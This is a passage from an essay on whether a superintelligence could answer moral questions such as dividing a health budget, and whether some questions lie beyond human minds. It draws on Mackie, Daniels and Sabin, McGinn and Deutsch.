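Oregon ran into this problem in 1990, when officials ranked treatments for the state's public health insurance by how much benefit each gave per dollar. The draft list put capping teeth above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can kill. The ranking followed from the method, but people found it absurd, and the state changed the method.

Moral realists think such questions have correct answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks. They point out that people disagree about many matters of fact, and that most people today think those who defended slavery were mistaken, not just that they had different tastes. Mathematicians discover truths without experiments, so perhaps careful moral reasoning can too. If the realists are right, a superintelligence might find the correct division of the budget, or at least show that some divisions are indefensible.

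Anti-realists think there is no such fact to find. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that moral facts would be unlike anything else in the universe, and that differences in how people live explain moral disagreement better than differences in how well they perceive such facts. Anti-realists can also ask what evidence a machine would use, since nobody has suggested a measurement whose result would depend on whether the 1,000 or the 10 deserve the money. If several superintelligences agreed, they might have found a moral truth or learned the same opinions from the same human writing.

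A machine would still be useful if the anti-realists were right. It could show people that two of their principles conflict, or work out what they would want if they knew all the facts. But there may be no single answer to what people want as a group, even if everyone's wishes are known. Suppose a third of voters rank cancer care first, then mental health, then dentistry. Another third rank mental health first, then dentistry, then cancer care, and the rest rank dentistry first, then cancer care, then mental health. Two thirds of voters then prefer cancer care to mental health, two thirds prefer mental health to dentistry, and two thirds prefer dentistry to cancer care.

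Some philosophers therefore look for a fair way to decide without first agreeing on the right result. Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed that health authorities should publish their reasons, rely only on reasons that the people affected could accept as relevant, and let patients appeal. A superintelligence could help with each step. It might also predict the outcome, but a correct prediction wouldn't replace the procedure, just as a perfect opinion poll wouldn't replace an election. Patients who lose out have a better reason to accept the decision if somebody has heard their case and has to answer for the result.

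A superintelligence could settle the factual part of the tenth question and rule out budgets that are worse for everyone. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about whether the rest has an answer. Until somebody settles that dispute, accepting a machine's claim to have found the correct budget would mean trusting its values as well as its knowledge.

### Questions beyond the human mind

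People have been able to ask all ten test questions. Wolpert's essay *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) considers whether there are questions people can't ask. A paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, can't wonder what dark matter is made of, or wonder about anything else. There may be questions as far beyond people as that one is beyond a paramecium. People couldn't even describe such questions, whereas they can describe Gödel's unprovable statements and facts whose traces have vanished.

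Wolpert thinks language may be the most important tool people have ever made for extending their minds, but he calls it "horribly limited" and thinks this severely restricts what people can think about. He ends by asking whether humanity's successors, including AI, might go further.

In 1989, the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that a mind can be closed to some part of reality because it can't form the necessary concepts, as a monkey can't form the concept of an electron. He thought the human mind was closed in this way to the link between the brain and consciousness. People know consciousness by having experiences, and they know the brain by observing it, but neither reveals what connects the two. McGinn believed the connection was natural and that a different kind of mind might find it obvious.

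By contrast, the physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that can be explained. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough memory and time, and Deutsch thinks that brains are general-purpose in the same way. So an alien or a machine might think faster and remember more than people, but it couldn't have explanations that people could never understand. People could make up the difference in speed and memory with their own computers.

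One difficulty for Deutsch is that someone can follow every step of a program without understanding it. A clerk with enough paper could check all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof without learning why the hypothesis is true. Deutsch can reply that the clerk could then look for a better explanation, as mathematicians are now doing. McGinn's argument also has a weakness, because people have repeatedly formed concepts that once seemed out of reach. The ancient Romans had no concept of an electron, though their brains were much like ours.

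The lack of a clear example is weak evidence either way, because nobody could give an example of a question that people can't ask. A superintelligence might think of one but be unable to explain it to anybody. If McGinn is right about people, his argument gives no reason to think that a machine could understand everything, and the machine would be no better than people at noticing its own gaps.

Deutsch doesn't expect anyone to run out of questions, because he thinks every solution brings new problems. General relativity explained the extra motion in Mercury's orbit, and within a few months of its publication Karl Schwarzschild had found a solution to its equations that physicists later recognised as describing a black hole. They are still trying to work out what happens at its centre, a question nobody knew enough to ask before 1915.
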